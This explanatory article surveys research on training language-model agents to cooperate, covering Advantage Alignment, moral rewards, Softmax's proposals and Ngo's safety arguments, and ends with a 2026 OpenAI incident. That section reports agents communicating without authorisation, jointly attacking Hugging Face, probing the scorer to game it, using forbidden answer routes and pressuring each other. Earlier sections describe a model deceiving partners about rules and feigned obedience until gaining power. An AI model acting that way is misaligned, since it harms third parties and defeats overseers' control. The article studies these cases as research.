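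| Game | Greedy, partner cooperates | Both cooperate | Both greedy | Cooperates, partner greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Split No-Comm | 141.7 | 127.5 | 82.5 | 68.3 |
| Trust-and-Split | 52.5 | 50 | 27.5 | 25 |

In Trust-and-Split, a greedy player gains only 2.5 points a round while its partner loses 25, so a fixed exchange of about a tenth of each player's reward would be enough to make cooperation more rewarding than greed.

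### Greed after ordinary training

Piche and colleagues first used a multi-agent version of GRPO, in which each model plays against a copy of itself and learns from its own reward. They trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. All of them ended up with the payoffs for mutual greed in all three games.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, every model started out more cooperative than that but lost the tendency in training. In the splitting games, the Qwen models improved for a while before becoming greedy, whereas Llama and Gemma started with low scores and became greedy without improving first. The models trained on Trust-and-Split told the truth about their hands but still asked for all the coins. Honesty didn't lower their rewards, since a partner that always asks for ten coins ignores the message.

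In another experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained against stronger models that could not learn. It began to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, after about 50 training steps, and the closed model GPT-5 nano after about 150. Some of its messages misstated the rules. When it held scissors and its partner held rock, it would write that scissors beat rock, so its partner should ask for less, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this.

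Both partners ran with low reasoning effort, and the GPT-5 nano result comes from a single run. The exploiting model had also trained against the partner it exploited. The experiment therefore shows that a learner can find weaknesses in a fixed partner, but does not show that greedy models can exploit any stronger model they meet.

### How Advantage Alignment changes the update

Learning-aware methods, also known as opponent shaping, account for an agent's effect on its partner's learning. One such method, LOLA, simulates the partner's next training step, but the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of parameters, which rules it out for language models. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari et al., 2024) derives a method that needs less computation. The derivation assumes that the partner tries to maximise its own reward and chooses a move more often the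 more reward it expects from it.

Under these assumptions, A can influence B as follows.

1. B makes a move, and A does better or worse than expected.
2. A's next moves raise or lower the reward that B collects after that move.
3. Training makes B repeat moves that high reward followed.
4. A therefore gains by helping B when things have gone well for A, and by hurting B when they have gone badly.

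The credit for A's move in round t, which replaces the plain advantage that GRPO uses, is

a_t + βγ b_t Σ γ^(t−k) a_k

Here a_t and b_t are the two agents' advantages in round t, and the sum runs over all earlier rounds k. The discount γ gives recent rounds more weight, and β sets the strength of the added term.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Piche and colleagues used β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. Suppose cooperating has an advantage of −1 for A and +2 for B, defecting has the opposite advantages, and there has been one earlier round.

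| A's advantage in the earlier round | Credit for cooperating | Credit for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | −1 + 1.62 = 0.62 | 1 − 1.62 = −0.62 |
| −2 | −1 − 1.62 = −2.62 | 1 + 1.62 = 2.62 |

Without the added term, cooperating would get −1 and defecting +1 in both rows. With the term, training favours cooperation after a good round and defection after a bad one, which is close to tit-for-tat. If β is too large, the term can reward mutual harm, because the product of two negative advantages is positive. Piche and colleagues therefore used the smallest β that reliably moved the models away from greedy play.

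Duque and colleagues proved that the added term averages zero when the agents are at an equilibrium, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium that agents can still reach. Like other shaping methods, Advantage Alignment fails the first test for an egalitarian design, even though both agents have the same role. But the rewards stay separate, and the trained agents can make greed unprofitable for whoever plays with them.

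*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) writes the formula for larger groups by summing the other agents' current advantages. The formula still uses a single total for A's past results, so the added term doesn't distinguish the partner that caused a loss from the others. This may matter less in practice than it seems. In Commons Harvest, Duque and colleagues tested five copies of their best agent alongside two exploiters. The copies had a normalised score of 1.63, while no other method exceeded 0.94.

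### Adapting the method to language models

The formula requires an estimate of each agent's advantage in every round. GRPO normally estimates advantage by comparing several answers to the same prompt, but in a ten-round game the prompt includes everything that has happened so far, so soon no two games have the same prompt. Sampling several continuations of every conversation would take too much compute.

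Piche and colleagues instead ran groups of complete games with the same random seed, so that every game in a group had the same hands or item values. A model's advantage in round 3, for example, is its discounted reward from round 3 onwards minus the average of the same quantity in the group's other games. This removes the effect of luck in the deal, but it doesn't fully isolate the effect of the current move, since the games may have gone differently in rounds 1 and 2.

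They also kept a buffer of earlier versions of each model. In half the training games, the partner came from this buffer, so a model couldn't succeed just by adapting to its latest copy. The table shows the average reward after training with each component removed.

| Training | Prisoner's Dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| Without the buffer | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
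| Without the group comparison | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| Without the Advantage Alignment term | 1.0 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

Only the Advantage Alignment term was necessary in all three games. The buffer was necessary in Split No-Comm, and the group comparison was necessary in Trust-and-Split, where private hands and free conversation make rewards noisier.

### Copies, cooperators and greedy players

The main experiments used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and eight training runs per game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the trained models cooperated with each other and with a program that always cooperated. Against one that always defected, they lost the first round and then defected. The next table gives average points per round in the other two games, with the Advantage Alignment model's score first and its partner's second.

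| Partner | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of itself | 109.8, 109.8 | 41.6, 41.6 |
| Cooperator | 134.0, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |
| Greedy player | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |

The cooperators and greedy players were fixed programs in Split No-Comm. In Trust-and-Split they were language models, with the cooperators trained on the sum of both players' rewards and the greedy players on their own reward.

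In Trust-and-Split, greedy players earned 50.6 points a round against a cooperator, which earned 17.5. Against an Advantage Alignment model, they gained only a small edge over their opponent and earned 30.0, well below the 41.6 that two Advantage Alignment models earned together. A new model trained on its own reward against a frozen Advantage Alignment partner learned to cooperate.

The cooperators scored lower than the Advantage Alignment models in both games, but failed training runs may explain part of the gap. Two of the eight runs in each game produced greedy models. If those two treated cooperators as the ordinary greedy players did, the other six would have averaged about 43 points in Trust-and-Split and their partners about 44, so those six would not have exploited the cooperators. The same calculation for Split No-Comm still leaves a gap, with about 131 points for the model and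 114 for the cooperator.

The shared reward worked better for a designer who controls both players. Models trained on the summed reward earned 49.9 points each in Trust-and-Split, almost the maximum. The Advantage Alignment models earned about 8 points fewer on average but gained protection against outsiders. Duque and colleagues had already seen that summed rewards leave small networks vulnerable to outsiders, since agents trained on them kept cooperating with selfish agents and never learned to retaliate.

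When Piche and colleagues told a model without this training to play tit-for-tat, it roughly did so in the Prisoner's Dilemma but failed to cooperate robustly in the splitting games, so instructions could not replace the training. The training may not carry over easily to other models. With the same settings, all three runs of Olmo 3, another 7-billion-parameter model, broke down after about 400 steps and produced malformed text. Advantage Alignment also needs the partner's rewards during training, though not afterwards, so if the models had different owners, the owners would have to share those rewards or train with stand-in partners.

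### Rewards for moral behaviour

A designer can instead use moral rewards to encourage each model to cooperate. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) fine-tuned the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0. The model had access only to the previous round. It trained either against a fixed tit-for-tat program, which the researchers chose partly as a "teacher", or against another learning model, with neither model acting as a teacher.

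They compared four rewards. The first was the model's own points. The second, which they call utilitarian, was the sum of both players' points. The third, which they call deontological, was -3 whenever the model defected on a partner that had just cooperated and zero otherwise. The fourth combined the model's own points with this penalty. The table shows which move earns more in the current round under each reward, whatever the partner does next.

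| Reward | Partner cooperated last round | Partner defected last round |
|---|---|---|
| Own points | Defect | Defect |
| Sum of both players' points | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Penalty only | Cooperate | No difference |
| Own points and penalty | Cooperate | Defect |

The models mostly learned the behavior you would expect from the table. Those trained on their own points defected even against tit-for-tat, probably because the reward for each move covered only that round, so later retaliation did not affect it. Models trained on the summed reward cooperated almost regardless of what their partner had done, even in another game where mutual cooperation gave the lower total.

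This makes the utilitarian model the easiest to exploit, as with other agents trained on a summed reward. Against a constant defector, it would get 0 points a round while the defector got 4. The penalty alone does not reward a model for protecting itself. In tests, models trained only on the penalty mostly defected after a defection, but their reward did not favour that over cooperating, so it may have been an accident of training. Tennant and colleagues tested the models against random players and did not measure how much a determined exploiter could take.

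The combined reward makes tit-for-tat the best policy in each single round, much as Advantage Alignment does in the long run. Its practical advantage is that the model needs only its own points and its partner's last move. But someone must define what counts as defecting on a cooperator, which is easy with two labelled moves and much harder in Trust-and-Split, where a player can lie, ask for six coins instead of none, or do both. Advantage Alignment doesn't need this definition because it uses each move's effect on both players' rewards.

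Moral rewards can also reverse earlier selfish training. A model trained for 500 episodes on its own points and then for another 500 on the utilitarian or deontological reward behaved in tests much like one trained on the moral reward throughout.

### What models do without extra training

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether capable existing models would cooperate in a public goods game without further training. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, and each received 20 tokens a round to keep or contribute. The game multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and shared them equally among the seven, so each token contributed returned only 0.23 tokens to the contributor.

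In every round, the agents also chose between two groups. In one group, members could pay 1 token to give another member 1 token or to take 3 away. The instructions gave the rules but no goal.

| Model | Average contribution | Contributions of 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% |
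| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

People in an earlier version of the experiment contributed 18.3 tokens on average. They relied mainly on punishment, while all the models gave rewards more often than punishments.

The reasoning models in the last five rows, which work through a problem at length before answering, contributed less than the other four models. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues concluded that better reasoning doesn't necessarily lead to cooperation. But o3-mini contributed more on average at higher reasoning settings, so the table doesn't show that reasoning itself causes free-riding. The figures for o1-preview and the high setting of o3-mini come from one run each.

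The distinction matters less for newer models. *CoopEval* found that recent models defected almost every time in one-off social dilemmas, with or without reasoning. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most games. However, the conditions were less favourable to cooperation, because the models were told to maximise their own points and played a single round, which left no opportunity for later reward or retaliation.

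### Changing the rules of the interaction

A company that runs a marketplace for AI agents may have no control over how others train them. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde argues that the company can't assume that every participant has had moral training, or that agents willing to sacrifice reward will remain so under stronger optimisation. He proposes changing the interaction so that selfish agents have reason to cooperate.

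*CoopEval* compared four ways to encourage cooperation, using six language models and four social dilemmas. One of the dilemmas was a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Contracts and mediation work differently from a partner's retaliation.

- **Contract.** Both players agree that anyone who defects on a cooperator pays it 2 points. Defecting on a cooperator then earns 3 − 2 = 1 instead of the 2 from cooperating, while cooperating with a defector earns 0 + 2 = 2 instead of 1. Cooperation is the best choice in both cases.
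- **Mediation.** Players may let a program with publicly known rules move for them. If both do, it cooperates for both. If only one does, it defects for that player. Delegating is safe, because a partner that stays out meets a defector.

Each model proposed a contract or a mediator, and the players voted on which to use. The table rescales the results so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the score after a simulated selection process in which more successful models became more common.

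| Rules | Average score | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| One round, no mechanism | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated rounds with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| New partners, with their recent record | 0.32 | |
| New partners, with their record and their past partners' | 0.23 | |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, all of these mechanisms can support full cooperation among selfish players. But universal defection also remains an equilibrium under each, and the theory doesn't predict which equilibrium the models will reach. Tewolde suggests that contracts and mediation did better because they make the changed incentives explicit, whereas a model has to interpret a partner's history for itself. The reputation systems also lacked a shared norm for judging that history, whereas Chiva Gil's agents had one. Models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in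 the last round than with partners that had no record.

Models' scores under contracts varied widely around the average. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.56 and GPT-4o 0.45. A score above 1 means that other players' losses or payments added to the model's own reward. A mechanism that makes cooperation rational can therefore still leave weaker or more generous models with much less.

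The near-perfect scores after selection show which existing models would spread, but they are little evidence of what further training would do to any of them. Piche and colleagues also used repeated games, and ordinary training still led to constant greed. Repetition seems to help models that already reciprocate, but it does not stop training from removing that behavior. Contracts might sustain cooperation better during training because they change the payoff within the round, where a learning algorithm can easily detect the change. *CoopEval* did not train models under any of the mechanisms, so this is untested.

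Like reward exchange, contracts need enforcement and a common currency. A contract that binds its signatories to cooperate can harm everyone else, for example if the agents are sellers who agree to keep prices high. Tewolde lists collusion against third parties among the problems his group has yet to test.

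## Softmax and the proposal to align AI through cooperative worlds

Most of the researchers covered so far wanted the agents in a training run to cooperate with each other. A more ambitious hope is that agents trained in a world where they need each other will come to care about others in general, including humans. The main attempt to achieve this comes from Softmax, a research company that Emmett Shear founded with Adam Goldstein and David Bloomin. Shear previously co-founded the streaming site Twitch and served as interim chief executive of OpenAI.

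### Organic alignment

In AI research, alignment usually means that a system tries to do what its developers or users want. Softmax's *Align to flourish* (2025) uses the word more broadly, to mean sharing fundamental goals, and calls alignment organic when the members of an interdependent group adopt the flourishing of the whole group as a goal of their own. It compares such a group to a body, in which liver cells and muscle cells do different work but all serve the organism.

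Softmax calls the alternative hierarchical alignment, where an AI system obeys a person or a set of rules. This works until the person or rules are wrong, and Softmax argues that it gets riskier as the system gets smarter. An organically aligned agent keeps learning its role from the agents around it, so greater intelligence should help it stay aligned. In *Emmett Shear on Building AI That Actually Cares*, an interview from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Shear also says he wants AI that can refuse harmful requests.

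Softmax plans to align AI in stages, starting with small groups of reinforcement learning agents in simple game worlds. If a group learns to align, it would count as a single, more capable agent, and these larger agents would then train together. Softmax expects that after enough repetitions, the agents will be able to form such groups with people.

The comparison with cells supports the proposal less than it seems to, because the cells in a body carry nearly the same genes, and most of them can pass those genes on only by helping the body reproduce. They are in effect a team with a fully shared reward, unlike people and AI systems. One critic also pointed out that evolution can't design anything from the top down, so its reliance on organic alignment is little evidence that control would fail.

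### Sharing reward by kinship

In Metta AI, the open-source research code behind Softmax's games, agents share rewards according to how closely related they are, an approach modeled on families. The designer can assign each pair of agents a random kinship score, put agents in teams whose members are all equally related, or build larger clans.

One simple way to do this would be to train each agent on its own reward plus k times the other agent's, where k is their kinship score. Suppose an agent loses 1 point by helping and the other gains 3. Helping then changes the helper's training reward by 3k − 1, a gain of 0.5 for close kin (k = 0.5) and a loss of 0.7 for distant kin (k = 0.1). Biologists use the same reasoning, called kin selection, to explain why animals help their relatives. Bloomin gives kin selection as the inspiration in a recorded talk, *Metta Learning*. Random kinship scores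 resemble the random stakes in Baker's RUSP.

The game doesn't require cooperation. Agents on a grid collect diamonds, turn them into energy at charging stations and spend the energy at a "heart altar" for reward. Every action uses energy. An agent can share energy or resources with others and leave markers as messages, but it can also attack another agent, which freezes the victim for a while and lets the attacker steal from it. Shields block attacks but drain energy.

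Metta AI's developers expect agents to coordinate with close kin, negotiate with distant kin and compete with strangers. This meets the second test for the design only among close kin, because robbing a stranger can earn a high reward. Agents from such a world may learn to sort others into relatives and strangers, and the setup doesn't determine which group humans would belong to. The developers present the link between kinship and cooperative AI as a hypothesis. They also plan to let agents choose mates and share future rewards with them, though agents would have to give something up to do so.

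### Cogs vs Clips

Softmax later built Cogs vs Clips, a game in which agents do need each other. *The Alignment League Benchmark* introduces it as the first of a planned series of games that measure how good a teammate an agent is. Agents called Cogs live on an asteroid, where they manage energy, gather resources and run assembly machines to produce objects called HEARTs. They also have to recover buildings from the Clips, a hostile swarm. The Cogs can communicate only by moving and displaying emoji, and the team gets one collective score.

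*CoGames*, Softmax's software package for the benchmark, describes a version in which teams capture and hold points on the map called junctions. At each time step, every agent receives a reward proportional to the territory its team controls. Agents pick up their roles at equipment stations.

| Role | What it does | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Miner | Gathers resources and deposits them at the team's junctions | Aligners, for the resources |
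| Aligner | Captures neutral junctions, at a cost of 1 heart and 1 unit of influence | Miners, for junctions |
| Scrambler | Disrupts the Clips' junctions, at a cost of 1 heart | Aligners, which can't advance until it has cleared the way |

The game also has a scout role. No role can succeed alone, and no Cog has the job of teaching the others, so the game fits the design better than most.

Anyone can submit a policy to the league, which puts it in teams with other people's policies. The main measure is value over replacement policy, the difference between teams' average scores with and without the policy. If teams drawn only from the existing policies average 40 points and teams that include the new one average 46, its value is 6. A policy that always mines would help a team of aligners but add little to a team of miners, so the measure favours agents that notice which role is missing. A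 free-riding agent would usually get a negative value.

However, the measure can't separate skill from concern for others. A Cog that would betray its team for one extra point gets the same score as one that never would, because every reward in the game goes to the whole team and betrayal gains nothing. Telling them apart would require a game where helping lowers an agent's own reward. The Cogs also practise driving out opponents, which is a bad lesson if an agent later sees humans as outsiders. Softmax has said it will add human participants to the benchmark.

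### What Softmax added in 2026

*Red Button, Blue Button* (Agarwal, 2026), an essay on Softmax's website, starts from a poll that had spread on Twitter. Everyone presses a red or a blue button. If most people press blue, everyone survives. Otherwise, only those who pressed red survive, so 490 blue votes among 1,000 people would mean 490 deaths. Pressing red is always safe, and nobody dies if everyone presses it. As in the Stag Hunt, the best choice depends on what the rest of the population is likely to do.

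Agarwal reports that language models tend to choose blue when they answer quickly and red when they reason at length, though small changes in wording can alter their answers. Agarwal attributes the quick answers to cooperative habits that the models absorbed from human writing, and the red answers to later training on mathematics and programming, which teaches them to treat everyone else's choice as fixed and work out the best reply.

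Agarwal proposes "Reinforcement Learning from Social Evolution" as a remedy. Models became much better at programming once developers trained them on problems with checkable answers, and Agarwal thinks social reasoning needs similar practice, in environments with real bargaining, coalitions, reputations, public goods and broken trust to repair. But it is much less clear what would count as success in a negotiation than in programming, where a program either passes its tests or fails them. Rewarding agents for their individual results would again risk exploitation, while rewarding them for the group's total would risk neglect of individual members.

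Agarwal acknowledges that agents in a competitive social world may get better at defecting and hiding their motives, and that the cooperative systems Softmax takes as models have produced cancers, slavery and factory farming. Part of the essay's case is that a world of many AI agents may be coming anyway and could be safer than one all-powerful system.

In 2026 Softmax also began to present itself as a universe of multiplayer games, with ranked leagues, for people and their coding agents. It claims that the cooperation and negotiation agents learn there will carry over to the real world. In October 2026 Softmax added two pieces by Bloomin and Shear to *Writing*, its list of essays and research, one on where trust in AI systems comes from and one surveying the main approaches to alignment. Softmax presents none of the entries on the list as an experimental result.

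Softmax has mostly published games, code, a league and arguments. *Alignment first, intelligence later*, a forum post by a supporter whose research Softmax has funded, reports that agents in the company's simulations tend to find stable roles and that their cooperation persists as they scale up, but it gives no data. The claim about roles is plausible, since Hughes and colleagues' agents also divided the work in Cleanup without instructions. No one has yet published a test of the larger claim that such agents would go on to care about people.

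### Food that takes many agents to gather

An earlier forum post, *Half-baked alignment idea*, proposed a world designed to teach respect for weaker beings. Its agents differ widely in intelligence, and each can expect to meet a much smarter one eventually. Food is plentiful, but securing it takes several agents. In one version, every agent produces tokens at a fixed rate, and the group exchanges them for food. If a meal takes one token from each of five agents, even the smartest agent needs four partners. Weak agents can also join forces against a strong one.

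Only part of the AI system would train in this world. The post's author imagined a "conscience" that would learn its values there, then stay fixed while it set goals for a separate, possibly smarter language model.

Other forum users doubted that the agents would learn the intended values. An agent might learn to look cooperative while doing very little. The others would learn to detect this, it would find a subtler trick, and the population could end up as skilled, suspicious deceivers. The author replied that real altruism is hard to fake, which is why evolution produced some of it in humans, and that the effect should be stronger where cooperation is well rewarded and food is abundant. But a designer can guarantee those conditions only in the simulation, and one critic objected that the agents might later face scarce resources and low rewards for cooperating.

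An AI might also notice after training that it can do well without human help. The author's answer is a fixed conscience, but this works only if the conscience learned to value others and not just their tokens. The system also has a loophole if agents can create new agents. One user suggested that a clever AI could build many simple programs that always support it, to outvote everyone else.

The author then added a rule for beings that, like humans, can't be copied or restored. Whenever one of them dies or comes to harm, all agents lose points. This rule protects people even if they have nothing to offer, but how well it protects them depends on the size of the penalty. Suppose 100 agents each lose 10 points when such a being dies, and one agent can gain 30 points by killing it. The killer still comes out 20 points ahead, while the other 99 agents lose 990 points in total, so the penalty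 has created a new social dilemma. A much larger penalty would prevent the killing, but then the penalty would provide most of the protection and the shared food would add little.

### Agents that learn to want power

In *Multi-agent safety* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo gave a reason to distrust this approach. If researchers reward a group of agents for gathering food in a simulated world, the agents may learn to communicate, form coalitions and work out how their world behaves. They may also acquire motives that help in almost any situation there, such as a desire for resources.

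Developers would later retrain these agents for real work. In Ngo's example, an agent that becomes a chief executive could lose its desire for resources, or it could realise that the best way to get them is to act obediently until it has more power. Ngo considered the second more likely because it requires only one extra inference, whereas the first requires removing a motive that long training has reinforced.

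Rewarding agents for each other's success doesn't solve this problem. Ngo expected it to be an easier way to produce cooperation than redesigning the world, but resources are useful whether an agent wants to benefit itself or others. An agent with 100 units of food can eat them or give them away, so training favours acquiring food however much weight the agent's reward gives to others' success. Agents can still earn reward by outcompeting rivals unless the world is purely cooperative.

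Ngo therefore suggested training some agents to have no goals of their own, by separating the planner from the worker.

1. The planner receives detailed instructions for a task that it can't complete alone.
2. The worker earns the same reward as the planner but doesn't see the instructions. It gets only short commands and feedback.
3. The instructions change, sometimes in the middle of an episode, so the worker has to keep listening.
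4. The worker trains on many kinds of task and with many planners, so that it learns to follow commands in general.

Any fixed goal the worker picks up should then handicap it in some tasks. If half the tasks require it to collect ore and the other half require it to give ore away, a worker that always hoards will fail half the time. Ngo also thought the worker should see less of the world than the planner, because a worker that knows more than the planner can sometimes raise their shared reward by ignoring a command.

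Ngo's design aims for obedience, whereas Softmax hopes for care. The design's main weakness, which Ngo acknowledged, is that a worker might learn to obey artificial planners but not humans. The planner and worker could also develop a private code that people can't use, and only the worker learns obedience. Ngo hoped that each agent would be safe when used separately, even if the pair could pursue goals effectively together.

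A reader of *Multi-agent safety* raised a deeper problem with obedience training in general. Agents that already want to survive and gather resources may learn to obey only because obedience serves those goals. Ngo replied that developers could start obedience training much earlier than training for a specific job, perhaps 20% of the way through instead of 99%, and could include instructions that conflict with what the agents already want. He agreed that the concern remained.

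In the comments on *Alignment first, intelligence later*, someone replying on Softmax's behalf rejects obedience as a goal. They argue that any fixed specification of good behaviour will fail in circumstances its writers didn't foresee, and that an AI that does whatever people want will eventually carry out a careless or malicious wish. In their view, only an AI that "has agency and chooses to care about us" is stable. The commenter they were answering agrees that an AI should endorse its own values, at least eventually, but thinks it could also follow a specification and accept correction.

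### Partners who cannot repay

Whether an AI would choose to care about people may depend on why it learned to cooperate. Baker's agents and several others learned reciprocity from varied partners. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025) write in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* that theories of reciprocity explain how self-interested individuals can achieve more together than alone. This explanation assumes that each side has something the other wants, but future AI systems may not need anything from humans.

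Suppose again that helping costs 1 point and gives the partner 3. The partner later returns a fraction r of what it received, and the helper values that later reward at 90% of an immediate one. Helping pays only if

0.9 × 3r > 1, or r > 0.37

As AI systems learn to do for themselves what people now do for them, r falls. Once r drops below the threshold, an agent that cooperates only for repayment has no reason to continue, however well its partner has behaved. An agent with a direct stake in its partner's reward can still have a reason, since with a kinship score of 0.5, helping is worthwhile even at r = 0. But somebody has to make the agent count humans as kin, and the agent has to keep doing so after training.

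One commenter on the Softmax post feared that organically aligned AI systems might come to see humans as parasites on the larger whole. Factory farming, which Agarwal mentions as a failure of human values, is a close parallel. People cooperate with each other on an enormous scale and treat animals that can't bargain with them very badly. But people also look after the dying and send money to strangers they will never meet. So human evolution shows that people can care about those who can't repay them, but it gives little reason to expect that concern to be reliable.

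A designer could include helpless agents in the training world so that the others encounter them. But if food takes joint effort, an agent with no token to offer is useless to the others, so they need another reason to help it, such as a stake in its reward or a reputation to protect. *Half-baked alignment idea* relies partly on reputation, since a smarter newcomer may treat an agent the way that agent treated weaker ones. An AI that was sure it would never meet a smarter agent would lose this motive.

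Cooperation among the AI agents doesn't help either if people are outside the group. Loyalty between agents could even make them harder to control, and OpenAI's multi-agent training may offer an example of such loyalty.

### Shear on stability and defectors

Shear accepts that organic alignment can fail. In an exchange with a critic on Twitter, he argued that once agents share goals, getting smarter helps them keep those goals and makes the arrangement more robust. But every agent has to align itself continually, and any step can be a mistake. He compared the failures of organic alignment to cancer and those of hierarchical alignment to coups. Human societies, which Softmax also cites as examples of organic alignment, have had many coups. A commenter on the forum post named Stalin and Mao as products of the same process.

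The critic asked whether the arrangement would survive if attacking were much easier than defending. Shear answered that a body needs both cells that generally try to stay aligned and an immune system for those that don't. He regards unlimited growth as a form of cancer, so in his view an AI that tries to take control of everything has by definition already gone wrong.

That gives the other agents a reason to stop it, but they also need the ability. Suppose a defector gains G points if it succeeds and loses L if the others catch it. Defecting has a positive expected gain unless the chance of getting caught is at least G/(G + L). If the loss is 90, a 10% chance is enough to cancel out a gain of 10, but a gain of 810 requires a 90% chance. An agent can't lose more than it has, while the gain from taking over could be enormous, so policing works better against petty cheating than against an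 attempt to seize power.

Who polices defectors also matters. If any agent may act against a defector, the design stays egalitarian, but each agent may leave the risk and effort to the others, as in Cleanup. If Softmax gave the job to particular agents, they would be supervisors, and the need to align them would bring back the problem of hierarchy that the company set out to avoid.

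## OpenAI's multi-agent training and the agents that gave up their own scores

Agents may carry cooperative habits from training into situations where nobody asked them to cooperate. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately collaborated and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Some gave up, or offered to give up, their own chance of success so that the others could learn something useful. An agent trained on individual reward has no obvious reason to do this.

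The agents were taking a cybersecurity test in which each had its own task and its own score. They were not being trained on these scores, so their choice to give them up probably reflects habits from earlier training. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

### What OpenAI says about the training

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that it trains its most advanced models to communicate through a collaboration tool. The tool lets a model launch a few subagents, divide a task among them and exchange information with them. This only partly fits the definition of an egalitarian design, because the launching model also assigns the work. In the July test, by contrast, no agent had the job of leading the others.

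In *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025), Epoch AI observed that many multi-agent systems still relied on elaborate prompts and predicted that training models for teamwork would replace this approach. By then OpenAI had a multi-agent team, which had contributed to its gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

After the incident, OpenAI searched records of the models' reasoning during training. In rare cases, agents had found their own ways to collaborate when the tool was switched off. Often, an agent found notes that another had left for itself, inferred that another agent was present, and tried to work with it. Training then reinforced the behaviour. OpenAI believes the agents had learned from the tool that collaborating was beneficial, and generalised this to tasks where they did not have the tool. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that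 offers the answer to one test question and asks for the answer to another.

In one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but the rate of more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they should not have, rose sharply. The research model therefore seems to have had the habit before the July test began.

The report gives no reward formula. It does not specify whether agents in the multi-agent training shared a reward or how a subagent earned credit for its part of the work. OpenAI also redacted some details of the research model's training from an independent investigation of the incident.

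### Agents that risked their own runs

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) analysed about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning. They work at METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from advanced AI. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack.

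Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of flaws in the test. They tried to find out how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it into passing them anyway. An agent could learn some of this only by risking its own run, which Wijk and colleagues call a self-risking experiment. The table shows five of the agents involved. An agent's budget limited how long it could keep working.

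| Agent | Position | Decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53927 | Small budget left | Tried something that might crash its run | Its transcript ends right afterwards |
| KAM1196A | Thought it had damaged its score | Promised to take part, tried to delay, then seemed to give in to pressure | Unconfirmed |
| EARLY | Thought its score was close to worthless, but had a very large budget left | Agreed to end its run early after others urged it to | Unknown |
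| URI23816B | Near the end of its run | Ran an experiment on the scorer with help from several others | The group learned a detail of how the scorer ran |
| 49903 | Still hoped to pass | Cancelled an experiment it had proposed itself | Submitted without it |

Nobody has counted how many agents gave up their scores. During another risky experiment, the volunteers suddenly stopped posting, and a fellow agent warned the rest not to continue. Seven agents had stopped running in the five minutes before the warning, and no more than four stopped in any other five-minute interval in the surrounding 16 hours. Wijk and colleagues could not confirm that the experiment caused the agents to stop.

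Several volunteers believed they had little to lose because they had seen the answer to their task by a forbidden route and expected the scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them. EARLY reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Recruiters also looked for agents with little budget left, and one told KAM1196A that it had no score to lose but could save hundreds of others.

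The agents that volunteered were wrong to assume that the scorer checked transcripts. OpenAI's version did not, so an agent could have passed by submitting the answer it had already seen. Some volunteers may therefore have given up a passing score while believing they were giving up almost nothing.

Agents that were still trying to pass provide better evidence of helping others at a risk to themselves. Some added to their final submission an experiment that could ruin it, and whose results would arrive only after their run had ended. One wrote that the results were "not useful to us, but shared pool. Still add." These agents were like players who know they are in the last round of a game, a situation that Baker's agents never faced. But they risked only some chance of failure, and agent 49903 decided that even this was too much. It estimated perhaps more than a 20% chance of ruining its task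 and less than a 5% chance that the experiment would help.

Free help was much more common. Wijk and colleagues saw agents share discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and they noticed no free-riding. Few agents worked only on their own task while the others looked for a general method. Explicit trades were rare. o3, an earlier OpenAI model, often withheld free help from copies of itself, but the two settings differ too much to credit the whole difference to training.

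### What a summed reward would teach

In September 2026, commenters online proposed that OpenAI had trained groups of agents on the sum of their scores. Suppose five agents each have a 20% chance of submitting a right answer, which is worth 1 point. One agent could forgo answering and instead gather information that raises the other four agents' chances to 30%.

| | All five try | One gives up to help |
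|---|---|---|
| Expected score of the agent that helps | 0.2 | 0 |
| Expected score of each other agent | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Expected total | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Chance that at least one answer is right | 67% | 76% |

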